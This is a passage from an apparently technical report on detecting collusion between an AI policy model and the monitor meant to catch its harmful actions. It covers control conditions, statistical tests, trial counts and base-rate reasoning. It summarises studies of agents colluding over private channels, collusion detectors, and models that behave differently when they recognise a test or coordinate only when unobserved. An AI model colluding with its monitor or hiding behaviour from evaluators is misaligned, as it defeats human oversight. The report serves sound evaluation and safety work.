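| **Mixed pair** | 4% | 5% | +1 point |

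Subtracting the mixed pair's one-point rise from the suspected pair's rise from 6% to 10% gives a difference of differences of three percentage points. If the suspected monitor always favours its own model's work, that leniency contributes to both the 6% and the 10%, so subtracting one from the other removes it. The mixed pair's rise might come from something unrelated to coordination, such as a longer prompt that makes every monitor less attentive, and subtracting that rise allows for this too.

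This assumes that without coordination the suspected pair would also have risen by one point. If it had instead risen in the same proportion as the mixed pair, by a quarter, we would expect 7.5%, and 2.5 points would be left to explain. The choice of scale can even determine whether there is anything to explain. If one pair rose from 8% to 12% and the other from 4% to 6%, the difference of differences would be two points, but both rates would have grown by half. An evaluator should be wary of a result that appears on only one of these scales.

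Subtracting the control result removes the effect of the monitor's self-favouring only if the self-favouring is equally strong in both conditions. A control that hides who wrote the work could weaken self-favouring as well as any coordination, and the difference between conditions would then include both. The monitor should therefore have the same information about the policy's identity in each condition.

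A larger problem is that the mixed pair may coordinate too. In the study by Ballestero and colleagues, the instruction to coordinate raised agreement by 14 points for copies and by an average of 16 points across all pairs of models. The difference of differences is −2 points, even though both groups clearly responded to the incentive. The odds of a match rose by a factor of about 1.9 for both, so copies responded about as strongly as other pairs. They matched more often because they were alike to begin with.

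A difference of differences near zero therefore means that the suspected pair coordinates no more than the mixed pair. Both pairs could be coordinating, or neither, so evaluators should also report each pair's change separately. The combined figure includes sampling error from four rates, so measuring it takes more trials than comparing two rates.

### Private channels as a control

Nakamura and colleagues varied whether two agents could communicate privately. Their AI agents had a shared job, such as dividing up software tickets, and discussed it on a public channel. In one condition, two randomly chosen agents also had a private channel. The instructions were otherwise the same, and nothing suggested that the two should collude. The researchers tested 19 models on ten random seeds each. Each seed fixed details such as the problem and the agents' speaking order, so every run with the private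 channel had a matching run without it.

A language model rated the agents' messages for collusion from 0 to 5. A second measure, *coalition advantage*, showed whether the two agents with the private channel came closer than the others to the best result available to them.

Adding the channel raised the collusion rating by 0.51 on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. Advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, about what we would expect if the channel made no difference.

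The researchers also tested whether each increase was larger than a series of margins, since a very small increase would hardly count as collusion. The increase in the rating was significantly larger than every margin up to 0.34, at the usual 5% threshold. The increase in advantage wasn't significantly larger than even zero, so the private channel changed what the agents wrote more reliably than what they achieved.

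Even the change in messages is open to interpretation. On one of the three rating scales, a 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation, so a half-point rise isn't necessarily a sign of harm. The private channel also gave two agents an extra place to talk, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of more communication. A third condition that gives the two agents an extra channel everyone can read would help separate these effects.

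In a follow-up, the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 seeds and found that the channel increased coalition advantage by 2.18 (95% interval 0.07 to 4.30). They had chosen this model because its increase looked large in the first experiment, and they describe the result as exploratory. But it suggests that an average over 19 models can hide a real effect in one of them.

### Agents that receive the instruction and refuse it

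In many collusion experiments, researchers tell the models to collude. The control models have usually neither received that instruction nor decided to act on it, so they differ from the colluders in two ways. Mohsin and Rahman separated these two differences by adding agents that got the same instruction and private invitation as the colluders, plus a sentence stating that they had decided not to take part.

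These refusing agents showed that two detectors meant to find collusion in a model's internal activations were mostly detecting that an agent had been told to collude. One published detector scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers, where guessing would score 0.5. Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt the second, which flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers, but only 19% of agents with no special instruction.

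A detector trained with refusers among its honest examples separated colluders from refusers perfectly, with a score of 1.00. The score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model was processing. The colluders and refusers then differed only in what they had written themselves, and the detector could barely separate them.

The same problem can affect a count of joint failures. If only one condition includes a harmful instruction, the instruction itself could raise the count, for example by distracting the monitor. Mohsin and Rahman's general rule is that a difference between two groups can be attributed to one factor only if the groups differ in nothing else, apart from what the agents write as a result. By this rule the refusers aren't a perfect control either, because their prompt contains an extra sentence. The researchers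 therefore rely only on conclusions that several comparisons support.

The other controls removed the motive or the means. All the instructed agents voted for the harmful option in 41% of the collusion episodes. The figure was 2% when agents had a private channel but an honest motive, and 4% when they refused the instruction. But it was 43% when agents had the harmful instruction and no private channel, and were told that nobody else had received the instruction.

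Removing the agents' motive nearly eliminated the harmful votes, while removing their partners made no visible difference. The comparison is rough because the count includes only cases where every instructed agent voted for the harmful option, which is harder to reach with more agents. Still, most of the harm in these committees may have come from agents who each followed the instruction and would have done so alone. A policy and a monitor that each had a harmful aim could likewise fail together often without coordinating. To check for this, evaluators can add a condition in which both models have the aim but each believes it is acting alone.

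### When the control changes the task

Removing the opportunity to coordinate means changing a prompt, a channel or a goal, and any of these changes can also make the task easier or harder. Even small changes in wording can have large effects. When Aharon and colleagues added a sentence telling models to choose as a person from Amsterdam would, the Qwen models' score on the Amsterdam questions rose from 1.77 to 2.98 under the pick instruction, which involved no partner. Changing the instruction from pick to coordinate instead raised the score only to 1.92.

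Ballestero and colleagues found a similar problem in their own experiment. Their coordinate instruction told models to think thoroughly, but their pick instruction didn't. When they added that phrase to the pick instruction and reran it on the 14 models still available, agreement between copies of the same model fell from 57% to 45%. Under the coordinate instruction, copies of these models agreed about 73% of the time, so the measured response to the incentive grew from 16 percentage points to 28. The mismatch had hidden part of the effect here, but in another experiment it could create the appearance of an effect that isn't there.

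The first remedy is to match the wording of the two conditions as closely as possible. The evaluator can also add a *placebo* condition, which alters the prompt by a similar amount without changing the opportunity. If the joint failure rate also changes there, the wording is at least partly responsible. The mixed pair is another check because a change that makes the task harder for all models should affect it too.

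Evaluators should also compare the attack success rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate between conditions, and recalculate the difficulty-adjusted baseline in each. Suppose the monitor's miss rate falls from 10% to 8% in the control condition because the prompt is shorter. Joint failures would fall by a fifth even if the two failures were independent. A fall in the miss rate could also mean that the monitor has stopped colluding with the policy, so the miss rate alone can't rule out coordination. If the mixed pair's miss rate falls by the same proportion, the shorter prompt is the more likely explanation.

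### When the models notice the test

A model that recognises an evaluation may behave differently than in ordinary use. Nakamura and colleagues didn't measure this directly, but they designed realistic, interactive tasks to make it less likely. Mohsin and Rahman tested one version of the problem by telling all the agents that a monitor was reading their messages and internal state. The same detector, at the same threshold, then caught 71% of collusion attempts, down from 87%. False alarms fell almost to zero, mostly because the warning lowered every agent's score.

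A shift in behaviour that affects both conditions equally does little harm to a comparison between them, but the problem is more serious if only one condition looks like a test. If the models recognise the control condition as a test and behave better there, they will fail jointly less often than in the other condition, and the difference will look like coordination. The two conditions should therefore look equally realistic. An evaluator can also vary test awareness by telling the models in half of the runs of each condition that they are being tested, then check whether the effect of the opportunity to coordinate stays the same.

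These controls cannot detect a pair that coordinates only when it is confident that nobody is testing it, because that pair would show no difference between the conditions, however carefully the evaluator matched them.

### When the models were told to collude

Instructing models to collude measures their ability to do so, but gives little evidence about whether they would collude without being asked. When Nakamura and colleagues told the two agents with the private channel to maximise their joint reward, the collusion rating rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models. When the agents had the channel but no such instruction, the rating rose that much in only two models.

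Evaluators can get closer to measuring a model's inclination to collude by letting it decide whether to do so. Mohsin and Rahman gave some agents the collusion instruction but told them they could choose whether to follow it. Of these agents, 1,802 joined in and 560 refused. They all had the same prompt, so the instruction can't explain why some joined in and others refused. But the prompt still proposed the collusion, and a model's response to a proposal may not reliably show what it would think of unprompted. Nakamura and colleagues came closer to testing inclination by adding a private channel without comment.

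Detectors developed on models told to collude may also fail on models that collude without being told to. Mohsin and Rahman applied their detector to another team's records of uninstructed collusion, and it did no better than guessing. A classifier that counted words scored 0.89, because those agents discussed their collusion openly.

Tests with instructed models are still useful for ruling out coordination. If a policy and a monitor can't raise their joint failure rate above the control when told to work together, they probably won't do so without the instruction. This assumes that they were trying. Evaluators can partly check this by testing whether the same models coordinate well on a harmless task.

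## Statistical tests and the number of trials needed

Evaluators who have a baseline or a control condition still have to choose a statistical test. In the 1,000-trial example, the same 60 joint failures are between 1.4 and 6.9 standard deviations above chance, depending on which of four standard tests they use.

All four compare an observed count, O, with an expected count, E:

z = (O − E) / SD

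SD is the standard deviation of the count under the null model, so z measures the gap in standard deviations. The tests below are *one-sided*, meaning only an excess of joint failures counts as evidence against chance, so z must exceed 1.645 at the usual 5% threshold.

### Matching the test to the design

Suppose first that the evaluator knew before the study that chance produces joint failures in 3% of trials, perhaps from a very large earlier study of the same models and tasks. The *exact binomial test* adds up the probabilities of 60, 61, 62 and so on, up to 1,000:

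p-value = Σ C(1000, k) × 0.03ᵏ × 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 60 to 1,000

where C(1000, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of 1,000. The result is about 6 in ten million. This test holds fixed the number of trials and the chance rate. The SD is √(1,000 × 0.03 × 0.97), or 5.4, so z is 5.6. The *Poisson test* is a close approximation for rare events, and it holds fixed only the expected count, here 30. It is convenient when the chance rate differs between trials, because the evaluator can simply add the rates up.

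Evaluators more often estimate the baseline from the trials themselves. *Fisher's exact test* is designed for a single two-by-two table of this kind, and it holds both margins fixed. Given 300 successful attacks and 100 misses, it asks how often a random pairing would put 60 or more of the misses on successful attacks. The expected count is again 30, and

SD = √(300 × 700 × 100 × 900 / (1,000² × 999)) ≈ 4.35

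so z is about 6.9. The exact p-value is roughly 5 in 100 billion. This z is higher than the binomial test's 5.6 because a joint failure count normally varies partly with the numbers of successes and misses, and fixing both removes that variation. For a single table, z is also very nearly the correlation between the two failures multiplied by the square root of the number of trials, here 0.22 × √1,000.

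When the tasks fall into several classes, the *Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test* does the same calculation within each class and adds up the results:

z = (sum of O − sum of E) / √(sum of variances)

It holds both margins fixed in every class. In the two-class version of the example, the calculation is:

| | Successes | Misses | Expected joint failures | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First 500 trials** | 250 | 90 | 45 | 18.5 |
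| **Other 500 trials** | 50 | 10 | 1 | 0.9 |
| **Total** | 300 | 100 | 46 | 19.4 |

The square root of 19.4 is 4.4, so z is (60 − 46)/4.4, or about 3.2, and the p-value is about 0.0007. Difficulty explains more than half of the excess, but the remaining excess would still be very unusual if failures were independent within each class.

Clinical researchers use this test to assess the hypothesis that a treatment had no effect in any subgroup. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) notes that the test needs a large enough sample, which researchers usually check with the Mantel-Fleiss criterion. This requires the total expected count to be at least 5 above the lowest total the margins allow and at least 5 below the highest. Here those limits are 0 and 100, so the expected count of 46 meets the criterion. The test can also miss an association that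 changes direction between classes, because ten more joint failures than expected in one class cancel ten fewer than expected in another. Evaluators should therefore publish the figures for each class.

A control condition calls for a *comparison of two proportions*, which holds fixed only the number of trials in each condition. Suppose the evaluators ran 1,000 control trials and observed 46 joint failures. Over both conditions the joint failure rate is 5.3%, and

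z = (0.060 − 0.046) / √(0.053 × 0.947 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 1.4

The p-value is about 0.08, which isn't significant. The gap is still 14 joint failures, but now both counts vary by chance and neither has fixed margins.

| Design | Test | What it holds fixed | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline known in advance | Exact binomial | Number of trials and chance rate | 5.6 |
| One table | Fisher's exact | Both margins | 6.9 |
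| Several classes of task | Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel | Both margins in each class | 3.2 |
| Control condition | Two proportions | Number of trials in each condition | 1.4 |

The last row is the weakest statistically, but only the control condition can help distinguish coordination from a shared blind spot. Using the same tasks in both conditions makes it stronger. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question when two models answer the same ones, because hard questions lower both scores and largely cancel out. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example puts the saving at a third, apparently through an arithmetic slip.)

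### Repeated runs of the same task

These tests assume that the trials are independent. That assumption fails if the 1,000 trials are 50 tasks run 20 times each, because runs of the same task share its peculiarities. The twentieth run of a task therefore adds less information than the first run of a new task.

In the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, each trial contributes (A − a)(M − m) to the excess, where A and M are the trial's two scores and a and m are the success and miss rates in its class. If both failures are more likely on a task than in its class overall, the task's contributions will all tend to be high. The *within-task correlation*, w, is the correlation between the contributions of two runs of the same task.

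If each contribution has variance V, the sum of k independent contributions has variance kV. Correlated runs add a covariance of wV for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of runs, so the variance becomes

kV + k(k − 1)wV = kV × [1 + (k − 1)w]

The term in square brackets is the *design effect*. With 20 runs per task and a remaining within-task correlation of 0.2, it is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, so the 1,000 trials are equivalent to about 208 independent ones. The SD grows by a factor of √4.8, which lowers z from about 3.2 to 1.45. The p-value rises to 0.07, and the excess is no longer significant.

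The 0.2 is invented, but published correlations are often higher. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, ran AI agents up to 64 times on each question and found within-question correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 on a tool-use benchmark. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found values from 0.59 to 0.95 for 16 models on 99 programming problems. These correlations are for raw success, so they include the effect of difficulty. The correlation in the excess is probably lower after adjusting for difficulty.

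Whether to apply the design effect depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Zhou and colleagues calculated confidence intervals as if all runs were independent. The intervals were about half as wide as needed for predicting performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as needed for describing the 99 problems themselves. A claim that two models fail together too often on a certain kind of task is a claim about new tasks, so it needs the design effect.

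Tasks can also be related, for example if evaluators write ten versions of one template. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew 100 maths problems from either 100 templates or ten. The standard deviation of the score between draws was 2.7 percentage points with 100 templates and 9.2 points with ten. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only about half of the time. Evaluators should therefore calculate the design effect for the largest group of tasks with a common origin.

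### Deriving the number of trials

The sample size follows from the test statistic. Let d be the true excess as a share of trials, and s the standard deviation of one trial's contribution. After N trials the estimated excess has a standard error of s/√N, so on average

z = d√N / s

The z from any one study varies around this average with a standard deviation of about 1. It has to exceed 1.645 to be significant. A normal variable falls more than 0.842 standard deviations below its average 20% of the time, so a study with 80% power needs an average z of 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.487. Solving for N gives

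N = 2.487² × s²/d² ≈ 6.18 × s²/d²

| Comparison | s² | Excess (d) | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive baseline of 3% | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0189 | 3.0 points | 130 |
| Difficulty-adjusted baseline of 4.6% | 0.0193 | 1.4 points | 610 |
| The same, with 20 runs per task | 0.0193 × 4.8 = 0.093 | 1.4 points | 2,900 |
| 4.6% control against 6% test condition | 0.044 + 0.056 = 0.100 | 1.4 points | 3,200 per condition |

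Adjusting for difficulty hardly changes the variance, but it cuts the excess by more than half. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the excess, so a smaller excess takes many more trials to detect. An evaluator who planned for the naive baseline and ran 130 trials would detect the difficulty-adjusted excess only about 31% of the time.

The last row requires about 6,400 trials in total, ten times as many as the second row, if the trials are independent. Repeated runs would multiply that number by the design effect. The figures are also slightly too low, because contributions vary more when the excess is real. Allowing for this raises the 130 to about 150.

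### More tasks or more runs

Evaluators with a fixed number of trials can run many tasks a few times each or a few tasks many times each. The table shows how this choice affects the example if the within-task correlation stays at 0.2.

| Runs per task | Tasks in 1,000 trials | Design effect | z | Trials needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 3.2 | 610 |
| 2 | 500 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 730 |
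| 5 | 200 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 1,100 |
| 20 | 50 | 4.8 | 1.45 | 2,900 |
| 100 | 10 | 20.8 | 0.7 | 12,700 |

However many times the evaluators run the same n tasks, the trials are equivalent to at most n/w independent ones. For 50 tasks that limit is 250. Reaching the required 610 takes at least 122 tasks.

Mustahsan and colleagues explain this by splitting the variance of an average score into two parts. With n tasks and T runs of each,

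variance = (variance between tasks)/n + (variance between runs)/(nT)

The second part depends only on the total number of trials, nT, while the first part shrinks only with more tasks. In their example, 100 tasks with four runs each give a standard error 68% smaller than ten tasks with 40 runs each. Zhou and colleagues found that even unlimited repetition would have narrowed their confidence intervals by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because about 80% of problems had the same result on all five runs.

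New tasks can be expensive, however, since someone has to write them and check that the harmful act can be scored. Zhou and colleagues derive the most economical number of runs per task:

best number of runs = √(variance between runs / variance between tasks × cost of a task / cost of a run)

A within-task correlation of 0.2 means that the variance between runs is four times the variance between tasks. The best number of runs per task is then twice the square root of the cost of a new task divided by the cost of a run. If a new task costs as much as 25 runs, the evaluators should run each task ten times.

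A single run per task is rarely the best choice, even when tasks require few resources. With one run, evaluators can't estimate the within-task correlation or tell a hard task from an unlucky run. Two or three runs per task were enough for Zhou and colleagues to do both.

### Rare joint failures

The formula for N relies on a normal approximation, which becomes unreliable when chance produces only a few joint failures. When the baseline is small and known in advance, the exact Poisson test gives a simple rule based on the number of joint failures expected by chance over the whole study.

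| Increase to detect | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures needed for significance | Joint failures expected if the increase is real | Trials at a 0.1% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 9 | 15 | 18 | 9,000 |
| Tripling | 3 | 7 | 9 | 3,000 |
| Tenfold | 0.3 | 2 | 3 | 300 |

Each row gives about 80% power. In the last row, chance would produce two or more joint failures in only 3.7% of studies. If the true rate is ten times the chance rate (3 expected joint failures), two or more will occur in 80% of studies.

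The evaluator divides the expected count by the baseline to get the number of trials. At a 3% baseline, detecting a doubling takes 300 trials. That is more than the 130 calculated above, mainly because the rule uses only the joint failure count and ignores the margins.

Evaluators who choose tasks with fewer accidental joint failures need fewer trials if coordination raises the joint failure rate to a fixed level, but more trials if it multiplies the accident rate by a fixed factor. Suppose coordination raises the joint failure rate to 1%. Detecting it takes 1,800 trials if accidental joint failures occur in 0.5% of trials, but only 300 if they occur in 0.1%. If coordination instead doubles the accident rate, detecting it takes 1,800 trials at an accident rate of 0.5% and 9,000 at 0.1%.

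Tasks with few accidental joint failures are probably better for detecting a monitor that reliably covers for the policy, but they are poor for measuring slight leniency. Attacks that are harder to miss could also leave less room for coordination, so the coordinated rate may not stay at 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also finds that the gap between the rates of harm under two hypotheses matters more than the number of prompts. For example, if a test elicits harm 90% of the time from an unsafe model and 10% of the time from a safe one, a single harmless result is as informative as about 4,400 harmless results from a benchmark on which the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. The paper also audits eight evaluation suites and finds them large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

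### Error bars when counts are small

Suppose a 1,000-trial evaluation has a known baseline of 0.1%, so one joint failure is expected by chance, and the evaluators observe three. The normal approximation gives a z of 2 and a p-value of 0.02, which looks significant, but the exact Poisson probability of three or more is 0.08. The approximation is wrong because a count with an average of 1 has a long upper tail and can't fall below zero.

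Confidence intervals have the same problem. For two joint failures in 1,000 trials, the normal approximation gives a 95% interval from −0.08% to 0.48%, which includes negative rates, which are impossible. The *Wilson interval*, which calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate, runs from 0.05% to 0.73%.

Miller (2024) complained that the literature on AI evaluations had largely ignored how other sciences analyse experiments. Miller recommended calculating standard errors using the *central limit theorem*, which states that the average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed, and adjusting them for groups of related questions. On one reading-comprehension benchmark, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one.

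Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accepted the need for error bars but objected to using the central limit theorem to calculate them for small benchmarks. In their simulated evaluations, where the true scores were known, nominal 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true score 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. If a model got every question right, the interval had zero width. Miller's adjustment for grouped questions also failed in small samples. Of the methods they compared, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals.

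For ungrouped data, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or simple Bayesian intervals. Intervals based on Fisher's exact test contain the true value at least as often as their nominal confidence level, but they are wider than necessary. Exact tests are conservative because counts are whole numbers. In the tripling row above, for instance, significance requires seven joint failures because six or more would occur by chance too often, so the actual false-alarm rate is 3.4% instead of 5%. This reduces power somewhat, but the reduction is usually acceptable when an evaluator might accuse two models of colluding based on a few trials.

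Later work has moved towards modelling the structure of the data directly. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, uses *mixed models*, which estimate the difficulty of each item and the sources of variance together. Qiu found that earlier results can help when a study has too few groups to measure the variation between them. When all the problems came from a single source, the usual method of resampling whole groups produced intervals that never contained the true score, while intervals widened using a correlation from earlier data contained it about 94% of the time.

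### When the baseline is uncertain

Fisher's test and the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test account for the baseline being estimated from the same trials. The binomial and Poisson tests don't, so they make the result look more certain than it is if the evaluator uses a baseline estimated from a modest number of other trials.

Physicists have studied this as the *on/off problem*. An astronomer counts photons with a telescope pointed at a possible source, then at empty sky, and both counts are random. *Evaluation of three methods for calculating statistical significance* describes a classic solution. Given the total of the two counts, the split between them follows a binomial distribution, whatever the unknown background.

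An evaluation might find 60 joint failures in 1,000 test trials and 46 in 1,000 control trials. Under the null hypothesis, each of the 106 joint failures is equally likely to come from either condition, and the probability that 60 or more come from the test condition is about 0.10. Treating 46 as an exactly known expected count would give a p-value of 0.027, which looks significant. If the evaluators had run 10,000 control trials and observed 460 joint failures, the p-value would be about 0.035, close to the result for a known baseline. Uncertainty in the baseline matters little once the control condition has about ten times as many trials as the test condition.

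*Significance of an excess in a counting experiment* (2017) points out that this solution doesn't apply if the baseline comes from a model instead of a count. Difficulty-adjusted baselines from item response theory come from a model. A rough approach is to add the variance of the model's prediction to the variance of the count. If a model predicts 46 joint failures with a standard error of 6, z for an excess of 14 falls from 14/√46 ≈ 2.1 to 14/√(46 + 36) ≈ 1.5. The standard error covers only the errors the model allows for, so the true uncertainty is larger if the model has the wrong form.

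### Testing many pairs of models

A crossed design with five policies and five monitors has 25 pairs. If no pair coordinates and the tests are independent, testing each pair at a 5% threshold will produce at least one false alarm 72% of the time. For 19 separate tests, one for each model that Nakamura and colleagues studied, the chance would be 62%.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 25 pairs the threshold becomes 0.2%, and z must exceed 2.88. The z of 3.2 from the two-class example would pass. The number of trials needed for each pair rises from 610 to about 1,400, since 2.88 replaces 1.645 in the formula. *Holm's method* is slightly more powerful and gives the same protection against false positives. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that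 exceeds its threshold.

A strict correction makes real collusion easier to miss. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for measuring how much AI helps people cause harm, argues that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends using 95% power and reporting both corrected and uncorrected p-values. For a single pair in the example, 95% power requires about 1,070 trials instead of 610. Evaluators can also use a lenient threshold to select suspicious pairs, then test only those pairs on new trials. The new trials are essential because a pair selected for its high count will look suspicious in the data used to select it.

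Selection can make a test meaningless. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) used records of thousands of AI agents posting on a small public wiki to test whether different agents edited the same pages close together in time more often than chance would predict. The first analysis compared the real number of these edits with the numbers found after shuffling the agents' names, and produced a p-value of about 0.0005.

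But an earlier step had already removed every pair of edits by the same agent, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs involved two different agents, and no shuffle could exceed that count. Murtuza noticed the error because the observed count equaled the number of pairs. When pairs were chosen without regard to the agents' names, the edits showed that the same agent tended to return to a page, not that different agents tended to cluster. An evaluator would make a similar mistake by choosing tasks for their joint failures and then shuffling the monitor's verdicts only within those tasks.

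### Stopping early

Trials cost money, so evaluators may want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Checking an ordinary test repeatedly raises the false-alarm rate, because each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. With five equally spaced checks of a two-sided 5% test, the rate is about 14%.

*Group sequential tests* correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Pocock's version uses the same threshold at every check. For five checks of a two-sided test, z must exceed 2.41 instead of 1.96. A study that runs to the end then needs about 23% more trials for the same power, but one with a real effect will often stop sooner. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, applied the method to 206 vision-language models. Stopping once a score was known to within 2.5 points saved 80% of the evaluation cost. They also describe stopping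 for *futility*, when a meaningful difference has become unlikely. Their method assumes independent observations, approximately normal results and a number of checks fixed in advance.

Other tests allow a check after every trial. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes one based on a running *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the results under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. Suppose the known baseline is 3% and the evaluator wants to detect a doubling to 6%:

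1. The ratio starts at 1.
2. After each joint failure, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.06/0.03, or 2.
3. After each other trial, the evaluator multiplies it by 0.94/0.97, or about 0.97.
4. If it reaches 20, the evaluator stops and rejects chance.

If the true rate is 3%, the ratio tends to shrink by about 1% per trial and has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the study lasts. If the true rate is 6%, the ratio tends to grow by about 1.2% per trial and reaches 20 after roughly 250 trials on average.

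This version needs a known baseline. *Safe Sequential Testing and Effect Estimation in Stratified Count Data* (2023) provides a test that covers several classes of task and allows their trials to arrive in any order. For estimates, *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that has a set probability, such as 95%, of containing the true value in every interval. An evaluator can therefore stop at any time and report the latest interval. Hsu and Shekhar also tested rules for choosing the most informative question next, and found that choosing at random sometimes worked better.

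If 20 runs of one task arrive in a row and the task makes both failures more likely, the likelihood ratio can climb quickly without any coordination. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (2026) handles related trials by updating the evidence once per independent block, which in a collusion evaluation would mean once after all the runs of a task. Studies that stop early also tend to overestimate the effect, because they are most likely to stop when chance has raised the count.

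### Planning a study

1. **Choose the comparison and the smallest excess that matters.** In the example, a comparison with a control condition to detect a rise from 4.6% to 6% takes about 3,200 independent trials per condition.
2. **Run a pilot or use earlier results** to estimate the attack success rate, the miss rate and the within-task correlation. Qiu recommends at least 15 independent sources with several problems from each. With only six, the predicted spread of scores could be 38% too low.
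3. **Calculate the number of independent trials.** If chance would produce fewer than about ten joint failures, use the exact rule for rare events instead of the normal formula.
4. **Choose the number of runs per task and multiply by the design effect.** With two runs per task and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,200 becomes about 3,800 trials per condition, or 1,900 tasks. Using the same tasks in both conditions may reduce this.
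5. **Allow for the number of pairs, the power required and any early checks.** Each of these raises the total.
6. **Simulate the whole study.** Generate results with no coordination and with the smallest excess that matters, then run the planned analysis on both. It should raise a false alarm in no more than 5% of the first set and detect the excess in at least 80% of the second.
7. **Write down the classes, exclusions, test and stopping rule before the first trial.** If the study is unaffordable, look for tasks with fewer accidental joint failures or settle for detecting a larger excess, and state that limit in advance.

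## What a positive or a negative result shows

In the two-class example, the probability of at least 60 joint failures by chance (the p-value) was about 0.0007. The probability that the models coordinated, given 60 joint failures, is a different quantity and may be very low.

Confusing the two is called *inverting the conditional*. Almost every cat has four legs, but most four-legged animals are not cats.

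### The Sally Clark case

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, was convicted in 1999 of murdering her two baby sons, who had died suddenly about a year apart. At her trial, the paediatrician Roy Meadow testified about sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), the diagnosis when a baby dies suddenly and doctors can find no cause. One study had put the risk at 1 in 8,543 for families like hers, in which nobody smoked, someone earned a wage, and the mother was at least 27 or had no earlier children. Meadow squared this figure and told the jury that the chance of two such deaths was about 1 in 73 million.

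The Royal Statistical Society (2001) objected that squaring the risk of one death is valid only if SIDS deaths within a family are independent, which nobody had shown. Unknown genetic or environmental factors could make a second death much more likely. Meadow had in effect calculated an independence baseline, and a family's hidden risk factors affect it in the same way that task difficulty affects the baseline in a collusion evaluation. Plus magazine reports mathematician Ray Hill's estimate that siblings of babies who die of SIDS are 10 to 22 times more likely than average to die of it too. Starting from the average risk of 1 in 1,303 for all families, he put the chance of two deaths at about 1 in 130,000.

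Squaring also magnifies any error in the original figure. In *Statement of Professor A. P. Dawid*, written for Clark's appeal, Dawid roughly reconstructed the study's data and found that the true risk could easily be three times as high, which would make the squared figure about 1 in 9 million.

The second error was inverting the conditional probability. Some newspapers reported 1 in 73 million as the probability that the deaths were accidental, which the Royal Statistical Society calls the *Prosecutor's Fallacy*. Two SIDS deaths in one family are very unlikely, but so are two murders, and the jury had to decide which had happened. Dawid showed the problem by applying Meadow's method to murder. Of the 649,489 babies born in England and Wales in 1996, 14 were later classified as murdered in their first year. Squaring that rate gives about 1 in 2.2 billion, which by the same reasoning would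 rule out murder.

Dawid then used invented figures to explain the correct comparison. Suppose two SIDS deaths occur in 1 in 5 million families like Clark's, and two murders in 1 in 15 million. Among 150 million such families, 30 would lose two babies to SIDS and 10 to murder. Without other evidence, the probability of murder for a family with two deaths would be 10 in 40, or a quarter. If the medical findings were five times as likely after murder as after SIDS, the odds of murder would change from 1:3 to 5:3, and its probability would rise to five-eighths.

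Later data also suggest that natural causes are more common. Newswise's *Repeated unexpected infant deaths most likely to be from natural causes* describes a follow-up study of bereaved families that identified 18 families with two SIDS deaths and two families with probable double homicides. The Court of Appeal quashed Clark's convictions in 2003, mainly because the defence had never seen test results that pointed to an infection in the second baby.

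### Three explanations for 60 joint failures

An evaluator can compare explanations for a joint failure count by the count expected under each. Suppose the expected count is 46 if the two failures are independent within each class of task, and 60 if the models either share a blind spot or coordinate.

The *likelihood* of an explanation is the probability of the observed result if that explanation is true. Its *prior* is its probability before the evaluator sees the result, and its *posterior* is its probability afterward. The posterior equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by the sum of those products over all the explanations. The priors below are invented, and the likelihoods use the Poisson approximation.

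| | Prior | Likelihood of 60 joint failures | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance within classes** | 80% | 0.74% | 0.59% | 36% |
| **Shared error** | 19% | 5.1% | 0.98% | 60% |
| **Coordination** | 1% | 5.1% | 0.05% | 3% |

All three likelihoods are low because any exact count is improbable, so only their ratios matter. A count of 60 is about seven times as likely under shared error or coordination as under chance. The probability of coordination therefore triples, but only to about 3%. The probability of chance falls, and most of the difference shifts to shared error.

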